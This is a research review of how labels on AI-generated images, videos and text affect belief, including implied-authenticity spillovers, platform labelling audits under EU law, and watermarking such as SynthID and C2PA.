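Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, in which people go on using information after a clear correction. One theory is that people build a mental model of an event and dislike gaps in it. The crash must have had a driver, and a viewer who discards the accusation has no other suspect. If the theory is right, a notice would work better by giving the true account as well as saying that the video is fake. Spearing and colleagues did not test this. Their warning said only that the content was "likely" false, so a little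 remaining suspicion was reasonable.

Warnings also had side effects. The general reminder that deepfakes exist gave no information about the video's source, yet it lowered average guilt ratings from 2.14 to 0.73 without making people more likely to think the video was fake. When Clark and Lewandowsky put the specific warning on the genuine recording of the bribe confession, the share of people who relied on the video fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. A guilty official could benefit from a wrong label, or from falsely claiming that a real video is a deepfake.

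### "AI-generated" against "may mislead"

Clark and Lewandowsky's warning described how the video was made and left viewers to infer what that meant. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, distinguish such process labels, which describe how content was made, from harm labels, which warn that it could deceive. They tested both on 7,579 Americans, each of whom saw one social media post with an AI-made image that fact-checkers had found misleading, such as one of Donald Trump confronting police officers during an arrest.

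Every label reduced belief in the post's claim. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered it by 0.14 of a standard deviation, "false" by 0.23 and "manipulated" by 0.27. A drop of 0.14 moves an average viewer from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 44th. In the second experiment, labelling the image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered belief by 0.34. In the first experiment, "manipulated" and "false" also made people less willing to share and like the post, but "AI-generated" did not reduce their willingness to share, like or comment on it.

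The researchers also asked what people had learned from the labels. People found "AI-generated" more helpful than "false" or "misleading" for understanding how the image was made, with vaguer wording such as "altered" in between. On average, they said every label, including "AI-generated", had helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true. People thus treat a statement about origin as a hint about truth. That hint was correct here because every image was misleading, but Altay and Gilardi's readers also took the label as a hint that true headlines were false.

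Platforms and regulators word their labels differently. *More Human or More AI?* (2026) lists Meta's "AI Info", TikTok's "AI-generated" and YouTube's "Altered or synthetic content", which does not mention AI. According to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026), the EU's icon reads "AI GENERATED" for content made entirely by AI and "AI MODIFIED" for human work that AI has partly changed, and publishers can add an explanation. The distinction could reduce the penalty for light use of AI, since Altay and Gilardi's readers did not rate headlines lower when they knew that AI had only polished the text. But "modified" could mean that AI replaced the background of an interview or the words the person spoke, and viewers would need the explanation to know which.

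More detailed disclosures do not always increase trust. LeeYouk describes research on news disclosures in which readers preferred detailed notices and checked sources more often after reading them, but trusted the outlet less and were less willing to subscribe. In LeeYouk's own study, 15 viewers examined posts about the US–Iran conflict that came with records of how the creators had used AI. Viewers who approved of a disclosure did not always trust what the image showed.

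### What would count as success

Supporters of labelling can answer that an origin label is meant to inform people and need not make them believe the content less. The drafters of the EU's code take this view, writing that the label does not indicate whether content is trustworthy. Gallegos and colleagues also note that labels can help people make informed choices, even if they don't change how persuasive the content is. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), the same team's brief for policymakers, accepts that labels may improve transparency but recommends combining them with other measures, such as media literacy education.

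If the aim is to inform, the right measure is how many more people know the origin because of the label. Gallegos's label did very well by this measure: 31% of readers thought an AI had written the message without a label, and 94.6% did with one. The label's lack of effect on persuasion is then harmless, or even good, and Wittenberg and colleagues make the same point about willingness to share. The fall in judged accuracy that Wang and colleagues found is a possible drawback, because a label meant only to inform should not make an accurate article seem less accurate without good reason.

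The European Commission also wants labels to help people make informed decisions and adjust their trust in chatbots. Testing this requires a second measure, how much more people believe true messages than false ones. A useful label widens this gap. Altay and Gilardi's AI label left it roughly unchanged, and Lin and Zhang's narrowed it.

How much a label should change belief depends on what the message's origin reveals. Readers can assess a policy argument on its merits, so Gallegos's participants may have been right to keep their opinions after learning that an AI wrote it. A fabricated confession gives viewers nothing to assess apart from its origin, so those who know it is fake should give it no weight. The policy readers may therefore have made better use of what they knew than the deepfake viewers did, although the policy experiment would count as a failure and the deepfake warnings as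 a partial success if the only test were whether a label lowered belief.

Warning viewers also does not fully protect the person in the video. People who read the warning still considered John Carter less suitable for public office than did people who never heard the confession, so Clark and Lewandowsky want regulators to consider removing or prohibiting deepfakes as well as flagging them.

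## Experiments that label only part of what people see

On a social media feed, posts with an AI label appear among posts without one. Someone who sees the label on one picture may conclude that the next, unlabelled picture is a genuine photograph, or may decide that AI pictures are everywhere and start to doubt every picture. To detect either reaction, researchers have to show people a mixture and measure how the labels change their judgement of the unlabelled items. They call this change a spillover.

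### Untagged headlines that seemed verified

The idea that a missing notice can mislead comes from research on fact-checking. After the 2016 US presidential election, Facebook began attaching the notice "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" to stories that fact-checkers had rejected. Fact-checkers can examine only a small share of what people post, so most false stories carry no notice. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) asked whether readers would assume those stories had passed a check.

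They began with a formal model of a reader who updates beliefs according to the rules of probability. A headline without a warning may be one that nobody has checked, or one that fact-checkers have found to be true. Because warnings remove some false headlines from the unmarked group, the rest are more likely to be true, and the reader should believe them a little more. In the model this happens whatever share of headlines the reader thinks fact-checkers examine. The effect disappears if fact-checkers also mark the headlines they find true, because then nobody has checked the unmarked ones.

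The first experiment tested this on 5,271 Americans, who rated 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw Facebook's notice on six of the 12 false headlines. Participants rated accuracy on a four-point scale, converted here to a scale from 0 to 100. The notice cut the average rating of a false headline from 22.0 to 18.7. In the group that saw warnings, the average rose to 22.9 for false headlines without the notice and from 53.0 to 54.2 for true headlines. These increases are tiny but statistically reliable. Of the participants asked about the unmarked headlines, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified them.

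A second experiment, with 1,568 people who share political content online, put a red "FALSE" stamp on 12 of 16 false headlines. Participants were told that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. The stamp cut the proportion willing to share a false headline from 29.8% to 16.1%, but for false headlines without it the proportion rose to 36.2%. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on most of the true headlines. In that group the rise disappeared, as the model predicted, and people were slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than people who had seen no stamps.

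Participants had good reason to trust the unstamped headlines more. In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true, compared with 16 of all 32 headlines. The extra trust was misplaced only for the four false headlines that had no stamp.

### AI labels on Instagram-style posts

Writers on misinformation soon suggested that AI labels might work the same way. First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* asks whether labelling some media could produce an "implied un-manipulated effect". Later researchers call this the implied authenticity effect.

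Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested for this effect in April 2025 with 877 German Instagram users. Each person saw 12 posts, mostly about politics, in random order. Six contained real news photographs, and six contained AI-generated or AI-altered pictures that had already circulated online, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. For two thirds of the participants, three of the six AI pictures carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". After each post, participants rated whether the event in the picture had really taken place.

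Both labels lowered the perceived authenticity of AI pictures by about 0.27 standard deviations, which would move an average viewer from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 39th. Unlabelled pictures were rated 0.057 standard deviations more authentic (95% interval 0.014 to 0.100), a change about a fifth as large, which would move the same viewer to about the 52nd percentile.

The unlabelled pictures included real photographs as well as AI pictures, and a rise in belief is welcome for the real ones. When the researchers analysed the two separately, the rise was clear only for real photographs (2.4 points on a 100-point scale). For unlabelled AI pictures it was 1.1 points and not statistically significant. The experiment was too small to establish that the two rises differ, but the separate results are less alarming than the average.

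The random order probably diluted the effect. By chance, a quarter of the unlabelled posts in the label groups would have appeared before any labelled one, when participants had no label to draw inferences from. It is unclear from the paper whether the analysis included those posts. If it did, the effect on people who had already seen a label was about a third larger than the measured effect.

### Labels that change belief in the claim

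Labels affect how people judge both a picture's origin and the truth of the claim beside it, though the two are separate. In *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, 11,044 people evaluated political news posts in two experiments. Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of AI images, as intended, but also reduced people's belief in the posts and their willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. When only some posts had labels, people saw the unlabelled content as more authentic, as in the German experiment.

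Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, varied the origin of a picture independently of the truth of the claim shown with it. They showed 24 news posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Each post paired a human-made or AI-made picture with a true or false claim, and there were six posts of each combination. One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI picture, and a third group saw labels that were wrong on one in three posts. Participants said whether they believed each claim.

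People tended to treat a label as a sign that a claim was false and the absence of a label as a sign that it was true. The researchers had hoped that labels might instead make people think harder about whether claims were true. The table compares both label groups with the group that saw no labels. The effect sizes are approximate and come from the coefficients of the published statistical model.

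| Picture | Claim | Change in correct answers when labels were present |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made | False | about 3 points more |
| AI-made | True | about 5 points fewer |
| Human-made | False | about 3 points fewer |
| Human-made | True | no reliable change |

Overall, people became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, with d′ falling from 0.47 to 0.41. The loss on false claims with human-made pictures is a troubling spillover, because an old photograph with a false caption is a common form of misinformation and should not carry an AI label. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people may have expected the platform to label all false content, or that the labels drew their attention to AI and away from older forms of deception. They also note that Altay and Gilardi found no spillover when they put AI labels on headlines, so the effect may be specific to pictures.

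People also relied on wrong labels. Those who saw faulty labelling were worse at judging false claims with AI pictures than those who saw accurate labelling. However, this difference would appear even if a missing label had no effect of its own, because with faulty labelling fewer of the false posts carried the label that helps people reject them.

### Suspicion when origins are mixed

The opposite reaction is distrust, and the best-known evidence for it comes from the years before chatbots. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, showed Americans short profiles of Airbnb hosts and asked them to rate each host's trustworthiness from 0 to 100. The hosts had written every profile themselves, but in the first experiment the researchers told half of the participants that an AI system had written them all, and showed them a video of this imaginary system at work.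 The average rating was 66.6 in both groups.

In the second experiment, participants learned that AI had written some of the profiles, but not which ones. The more strongly they suspected AI, the less they trusted the host. But people may suspect AI because they already distrust a host. The third experiment therefore used profiles that an earlier group had consistently found either AI-like or human-like, and randomly varied what 208 participants were told about the profiles.

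| What participants learned | Average trust in hosts with human-like profiles | Average trust in hosts with AI-like profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts wrote all the profiles | 69.3 | 71.1 |
| AI wrote some, no labels | 71.5 | 70.3 |
| AI wrote some, every profile labelled | 71.3 | 68.7 |
| AI wrote some, participants first rated how likely AI was | 69.4 | 66.2 |

Trust in AI-like profiles fell relative to human-like ones in all three groups that knew of a mixture, and fell most when participants had to think about origin before rating trust. Jakesch and colleagues call this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. They argue that it occurs because origin is useful for comparing hosts only when it varies.

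Participants distrusted only the hosts whose own writing resembled what people expected from a machine. Hosts with human-like profiles were rated no lower, and in two of the groups their ratings were about two points higher than in the group that believed hosts had written everything, although these gains were not statistically significant.

Dibia found similar suspicion in an ordinary market with no labels. The study used a language model to score how strongly reviewers suspected that AI had written the book in 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers, collected in early 2026. Reviewers made the accusation in 4.4% of the reviews. The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI, though this is only 13 of 37 reviews. Gardening books had the next highest rate, at 5.7%, partly because of invented authors and AI-made illustrations.

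Some accusations rested on evidence. For example, several reviewers of one book independently pointed to pasted chatbot responses or an author who did not seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow or formulaic writing. Reviewers who suspected AI also complained more about thin content than other critics, so poor quality may prompt the suspicion, and the suspicion may also make a book seem worse. Dibia did not establish which books AI had written, and the sample deliberately favoured harsh and prominent reviews. The figures therefore describe what shoppers see when they read criticism, and the share of all readers who suspect AI may be much lower.

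Suspicion also harms genuine pictures. In *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, participants correctly identified 81.8% of AI-made political images but only 64.1% of authentic ones, mistaking the rest for AI. They often made this mistake when a real picture conflicted with their party's views. In the British newsletter experiment, Adena and colleagues estimated that demand fell by about ten percentage points among people who suspected an AI picture, rightly or wrongly.

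### Which reaction to expect

A missing label should reassure people most when they have noticed labels elsewhere and believe that nearly everything that needs a label gets one. The results with "TRUE" stamps support this, since the reassurance disappeared when the stamps made it clear that unstamped headlines had not been checked. People are more likely to be suspicious when they know AI content is present but have no labels to identify it, as on Amazon. They then judge by style, quality and subject, and more readily suspect that a bad gardening book is AI-generated than a good one.

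Asking people about origin also tends to make them more suspicious. It produced the largest drop in trust in the Airbnb experiment, and a news story about AI fakes might have the same effect on someone scrolling through a feed.

The two reactions can occur in the same person. Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, showed people labelled synthetic images, then asked about unlabelled synthetic ones. The labels barely changed how human-made the later images seemed. The researchers argue that the missing label made these images seem more authentic, but that the earlier labels cancelled this out by making people more sceptical in general. The two separate effects are less certain than the near-zero total, because researchers can randomise who sees labels but not who becomes sceptical. The total is consistent with the small, unreliable rise for unlabelled AI pictures in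 the German experiment.

People may rely on labels even when they doubt them. Of the group that saw accurate labels throughout, 67.3% told Höltervennhoff and colleagues that they had noticed unlabelled AI pictures, although there were none. The question was leading, but the answers suggest that many people already consider labelling incomplete. The group's judgements still followed the labels.

### Spillover against direct benefit

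Labels lower belief in the fakes that carry them and may raise belief in unlabelled fakes. If belief falls by *b* for labelled fakes and rises by *s* for unlabelled ones, labelling reduces average belief in fakes only if the labelled share is greater than *s* / (*s* + *b*).

| Experiment | Effect on fakes with a notice (*b*) | Effect on fakes without one (*s*) | Share that must carry a notice to break even |
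|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, belief in headlines | 3.3 points lower | 0.9 points higher | 21% |
| Pennycook and colleagues, willingness to share | 13.7 points lower | 6.4 points higher | 32% |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues, belief in pictures | 9.1 points lower | 1.1 points higher | 11% |

For the German experiment, using the average rise for all unlabelled pictures (1.9 points) gives 17%, and using the top of its margin of error gives 25%. Labelling half of the fakes would therefore have reduced belief overall in every case. But the formula treats the spillover as fixed. People who rarely see a label may infer little from its absence, so low coverage may do less harm than the table implies. If labels became common enough for people to depend on them, each unlabelled fake would probably gain more credibility.

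Pawelczyk and colleagues argue that the ratio of the two effects is not all that matters, because even a small rise in belief could be harmful across the very large number of fakes that platforms miss. A forger can also deliberately remove the mark from one important fake, which then gets the full rise in belief that labels on other content cause.

The break-even share also leaves out true claims. In the experiment with four kinds of post, labels led to a loss of about five points on true claims with AI pictures and a gain of about three on false ones. A feed would need nearly two false posts with AI pictures for every true one to offset that loss, and more to offset the harm from false captions on real photographs. News organisations now rarely illustrate stories with realistic AI pictures, which limits the loss, but it would grow if the practice spread.

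One possible remedy is to label genuine material too, as the "TRUE" stamps did. YouTube already shows "Captured with a camera" on videos whose metadata confirms it. Such a label guarantees less than a fact-checker's stamp, because a genuine photograph can accompany a false claim. People who read origin labels as judgements about truth might believe that claim more. People also became less willing to share true headlines that lacked a stamp, and origin labels could similarly disadvantage photographers whose cameras do not record the necessary data.

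### What a ten-minute survey leaves out

The German participants took about ten minutes to judge 12 posts, but someone who uses Instagram daily may see thousands over several months and could learn how much the labels miss. Many of the 18 people in focus groups run by Höltervennhoff and colleagues said they would lose confidence in the labels if they saw mislabelled images, though some would tolerate an occasional error. If experience reduces trust in labels, implied authenticity should shrink and suspicion should grow. People might also stop noticing the labels, which would weaken both the direct benefit and the spillover.

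The surveys also asked about authenticity or truth after every post. Someone scrolling for entertainment may never consider either, and the false fame experiments showed that asking such a question can greatly change how people use what they know. The researchers blurred account names and left out likes and comments. This isolates the effect of the label, but on a real feed the name of a trusted friend or newspaper could easily matter more than a missing label.

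The German participants were 31 on average and rated themselves highly on internet skills, and only four of the 877 were 65 or older. Older people did worse at recognising AI portraits in the research on images, and in the German data older participants also believed AI pictures more. Older people might rely more heavily on a missing label, or might not notice the labels at all. Answering these questions would take a field experiment in which a platform gave groups of users feeds with different shares of labelled content for several months.

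## Audits of how much AI content carries a label

Label coverage is the share of AI-made content that carries a visible label, and it affects what a reader can infer from a missing label. Some auditors measure it by uploading their own AI-made files and counting how many the platform labels. Others collect posts that platforms show to users, identify the AI-made ones, and count how many of those have labels. Platforms label more than they did in 2025, but in the most recent audit two thirds of the deepfakes on sensitive topics had no label.

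### From the generator to the feed

Suppose someone asks Google's Gemini for a realistic video of a flooded street and posts it on TikTok. Gemini gives the file a record called Content Credentials, which includes a standard tag for AI-made media. The record follows a specification by C2PA, an industry coalition, and has a digital signature that reveals any tampering. Gemini also puts an invisible watermark, SynthID, into the picture itself.

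When a video is uploaded, TikTok's software looks for marks it can read and adds a label if it finds one. Like all platforms, TikTok also processes the file. Any recompression or change of format breaks the match between the signed record and the file, even if the picture looks the same, according to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026). In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) rate watermarks, but not signed metadata, as able to withstand removal by platforms. They recommend using both, because a watermark can carry an identifying number that lets software find the original record after a platform has stripped it from the file.

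Labelling can fail at any step between the generator and the viewer. The person may have used a generator that adds no marks, or may post a screenshot, which doesn't carry the original file's metadata. The platform may not read the kind of mark in the file, or may show the label where few people look. If a viewer downloads the clip and posts it elsewhere, the watermark may be the only mark left for the next platform to detect. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains that a surviving watermark can identify the generator without revealing what happened to the file afterwards.

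### What EU law expects of platforms

The AI Act's labelling duties exempt private individuals and do not bind platforms that only host other people's posts. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, partly fills this gap by requiring platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to identify and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to elections, public security or fundamental rights. Article 35(1)(k) lists one way to do so, which is to put "prominent markings" on deceptive synthetic images, audio and video and give users a function to declare such content. The article covers fakes made with any technique, including ordinary editing software.

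The DSA requires only that a platform's measures be reasonable, proportionate and effective, so labelling is not a strict duty. The European Commission's 2024 election guidelines go further, recommending that platforms label deepfakes and keep the label when people reshare the post. Neither text specifies what a label should look like or how platforms should handle mistakes.

The platforms have therefore written their own rules. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) found that just over two thirds of 40 popular platforms had explicit policies on AI content in spring 2025. In August 2026 Instagram required creators to label realistic AI video and sound but not still images. X offered creators a label without requiring them to use it.

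### Uploading marked files

In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms. The files' marks were intact, which should have made them the easiest to label, but only 169 posts (33%) received a correct label. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool.

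Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and every platform except Instagram had improved. In September 2026 Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues ran a similar test for *Drowning in AI Slop*, the most thorough audit so far. They asked ten AI tools for a realistic image and video of a person walking down a street, and uploaded the resulting 17 files from an empty account. After 24 hours, the platforms had automatically labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

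| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's test, March 2026 | Labelled in *Drowning in AI Slop*, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | 14 of 17 files (82%) |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 files (59%) |
| YouTube | about half | 5 of 8 files (63%) |
| X | – | 7 of 17 files (41%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | – |
| Pinterest | 67% | – |

Instagram went from worst to best in six months. The IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, suggests that Instagram scored low in March because it read the AI tag only in a file's ordinary metadata. Meta's generator writes the tag there, but Google and OpenAI put it inside the signed C2PA record. LinkedIn had the opposite problem, recognising everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta.

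By September Instagram was labelling files from Google, OpenAI, Grok and Adobe. The Grok and Adobe files carried a signed record but no SynthID watermark, so Instagram had probably begun to read the records. The tests also differed in other ways. Indicator used three companies' tools and found that the device used for uploading affected the result, while Rijsbosch and colleagues tried many more tools with one file of each type. Because the sample was only 17 files, Instagram's true rate could plausibly be from about 59% to 94%, but even 59% is far above 14%.

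Platforms did not always label files that carried a readable mark. Fifteen of the 17 files had one, and the other two, from the generator Luma, had only a visible logo. The platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads of the 15 files with readable marks, or 65%. TikTok and YouTube both failed to label an OpenAI video with a valid signed record. YouTube did label Luma's video, perhaps because it introduced its own detection system in May 2026 and no longer depends entirely on marks.

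Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded their posts where the platform allowed it. Most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could still detect. Only TikTok consistently added a new mark recording its own label, so a clip labelled on Instagram or X may reach the next platform with little to identify it as AI-generated. The public cannot rely on the companies behind the generators for help either. In August 2026 Indicator looked for detection tools from 13 companies, found six, and fooled all but one.

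### Posts that people actually see

The uploads show what platforms do with untouched files. To find out what users encounter, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube at the end of August 2026, using 15 keywords related to the DSA's systemic risks, such as "war", "trump" and "migrants", and five about AI, such as "deepfake". Removing duplicates and posts that were too old left 10,722 posts.

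| Platform | Risk-keyword posts with an AI label | AI-keyword posts with an AI label | Labels visible without opening the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 19% | 74% | 60% |
| TikTok | 11% | 50% | 100% |
| X | 1% | 18% | 100% |
| YouTube | 5% | 33% | 82% |

These percentages don't show what share of AI content was labelled, because nobody knows how many of the 10,722 posts were AI-generated. X's 1% could reflect poor labelling or less AI content.

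To measure label coverage, three of the researchers examined a random subsample of 500 posts, 400 of them found with risk keywords. They first looked for clear signs that a post was generated or manipulated, such as impossible shadows or garbled lettering. They then used the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, whose definition closely resembles the DSA's, to decide whether it was a deepfake, imagining a viewer with little digital experience watching once at normal speed. They found 43 deepfakes among the 400 risk-keyword posts, and 14 of the deepfakes (33%) carried the platform's AI label. The deepfakes in the subsample had a median of 160,000 views.

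If the 43 are treated as a random sample, the true figure could lie anywhere from about 20% to 47%, rather than exactly 33%. The coders also initially disagreed on whether something was a deepfake in about one post in six. Still, the 33% is well below the 61% in the upload test, even though it includes labels that creators added themselves and the 61% counts only automatic ones. This may be because people who post deepfakes about war or politics remove the marks or use generators that add none.

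Expert inspection is also an imperfect standard. Five posts carried an AI label even though the coders had spent considerable time on them and found no clear signs of AI. Either the coders missed convincing fakes or somebody labelled genuine footage by mistake. If the coders missed fakes, they could also have missed some that carried no label, and true coverage could be lower than 33%.

An earlier audit, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), examined the top search results for hashtags such as #health and #history in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Coders viewed the images without labels or captions to avoid being influenced by them. About 25% of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, and roughly half of those disclosed it. Creators, not TikTok, had labelled all but one of the labelled videos. Of the videos made entirely with AI, 53% carried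 a label, compared with 17% of those that mixed AI with real footage. On Instagram, three of 13 AI posts had a label.

By August 2026 creators accounted for only 37% of the labels on TikTok and 42% on Instagram. These shares are good evidence that automatic labelling has grown, although the two audits used different search terms. They do not show that coverage has improved, because the 2025 figure of about half is for all AI imagery, with hashtags counted as disclosure, while the 33% is for deepfakes alone, with only platform labels counted.

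Advertisers may do worse still, though they are more likely than private users to have a legal duty to label. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a study by Resemble AI of advertisements from 509 brands. Resemble AI sells AI detection, so it has an interest in finding undisclosed AI. Not every flagged advertisement would need a label, since the EU's labelling duty covers only deepfakes.

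### How much a missing label should reassure

Suppose that AI made a share *p* of all posts, that a share *c* of those carry a label, and that nobody labels human-made posts by mistake. The posts without a label then consist of the AI posts that slipped through, *p*(1 − *c*), and all the human ones, 1 − *p*. Added together, these come to 1 − *pc*, so the probability that an unlabelled post is AI-made is

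P(AI | no label) = *p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*)

If *p* = 25%, as in the TikTok search results, and *c* = 33%, as for the deepfakes, then 25 of every 100 posts are AI-made and about eight of those carry a label. That leaves 17 AI posts among the 92 without a label, or 18%. A viewer who notices that a post has no label should lower the estimated chance that it is AI-made from 25% to only about 18%. If coverage were 95%, just over one of the 25 AI posts would lack a label, and the estimate would fall to 1.6%.

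| Share of posts that AI made | Estimate for an unlabelled post, coverage 33% | Coverage 61% | Coverage 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 18% | 12% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 40% | 28% | 4.8% |

The formula is simpler in odds, because a missing label multiplies the odds that a post is AI-made by 1 − *c*. Coverage of 33% cuts those odds by a third, and coverage of 95% divides them by 20. For a missing label to lower an estimate from 25% to 5%, platforms would have to label about 84% of AI posts.

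These inputs are illustrative. The 25% comes from one platform in June 2025 and includes AI content of every kind, while the 33% comes from four platforms a year later and covers only deepfakes. The uncertainty in the 33% alone would put the answer anywhere from 15% to 21%. Using the risk-keyword posts for both inputs leads to much the same conclusion. Deepfakes made up 11% of those posts and would make up about 8% of the unlabelled ones.

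Coverage also varies between posts. Someone who wants a fake to pass as real can strip its marks and leave the label off. For such a fake, *c* is close to zero, so the missing label is almost no evidence that the post is real. In the experiments on partly labelled feeds, labelling lowered average belief in fakes only if coverage exceeded a break-even share, which ranged from 11% to 32%. Coverage of 33% is just above the top of that range, but the lower end of its margin of error is not.

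### What an outside audit cannot see

An auditor can establish that a post carried a label, but not that anyone noticed it. Four in ten of Instagram's labels appeared only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open. Of the AI-made posts in the subsample with a visible mark in the picture itself, nearly half had only a small Gemini logo in the corner. The memory experiments suggest that many readers miss even a plainly worded notice, so the share of fakes that viewers recognise because of a label must be lower than 33%, perhaps much lower.

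Auditors also miss whatever platforms have already deleted or hidden, and labelling is only one of the measures platforms use. In an EU database of moderation decisions, Instagram reported removing or demoting 99.97% of the posts whose decisions were tagged "synthetic media". The database has no filter for labelling decisions. Researchers' data access under the DSA does not include AI labels either, so Rijsbosch and colleagues had to extract them from the platforms' web pages and apps. They searched by keyword with new accounts, so a person's feed may contain far more or far less AI content than they found.

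### Text

None of these platform audits covered written posts. Text is also harder to trace, because metadata is attached to a file, such as a PDF, and is lost when someone copies a paragraph out of it.

A text watermark survives copying because it lies in the choice of words. Google's version, SynthID-Text, uses a secret key and the preceding few tokens (words or pieces of words) to score candidates for the next token, and slightly favours those with high scores. A detector with the key can then check whether a passage scores higher than expected by chance. *Watermarking* (2026) reports that Google tested the system on about 20 million Gemini responses and found no significant drop in users' ratings. The watermark is easier to detect in longer passages and in those where the model had a real choice of words. A list of capital cities, for example, leaves little to vary.

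Anthropic has used SynthID-Text by default in new models since August 2026, and by November its list of marked models included older ones, according to *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026). Anthropic says the mark survives light edits but not a complete rewrite. A detected mark shows that a model was involved, but not whether the model wrote the text or heavily edited a person's draft, as *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026) notes. A newspaper could not use the mark to decide whether an article needs a label under EU law, because that depends on whether an editor reviewed the text.

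The best evidence on disclosure in text depends on detection software that judges a text by its style, which needs no watermark and no cooperation from the model's provider. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It flagged 9.1% as partly or wholly AI-written. The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed the use of AI.

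Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, but false alarms are unlikely to explain the result. Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have written one with a chatbot. At that rate, about 170 of the roughly 17,000 flagged news articles would be mistakes. In a test sample, a rival detector, GPTZero, matched 98% of Pangram's "human" verdicts but only 78% of its "AI" verdicts, partly because the two treat mixed texts differently. Neither detector can distinguish articles drafted by AI from those edited by it.

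Russell and colleagues also checked facts by hand in 200 articles. They found at least one invented claim, such as a fabricated quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41% of the articles that Pangram classified as AI-generated and in 5% of those it classified as human-written. Readers of unlabelled AI news may therefore be missing a useful warning, although the difference between the two rates could partly reflect the kinds of newspaper that use AI most.

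Seven of the 200 articles (3.5%) carried a disclosure, about a tenth of the figure for deepfakes, but the two figures measure different things. The American newspapers had no general duty to disclose, and only 12 of the 200 had a public policy that allowed AI use and set conditions for it. The audit also predates August 2026, when the EU's duty to label some AI text took effect. An audit of that duty would need to find out which unlabelled articles an editor had checked, and that information is in the publisher's records, not in the text.
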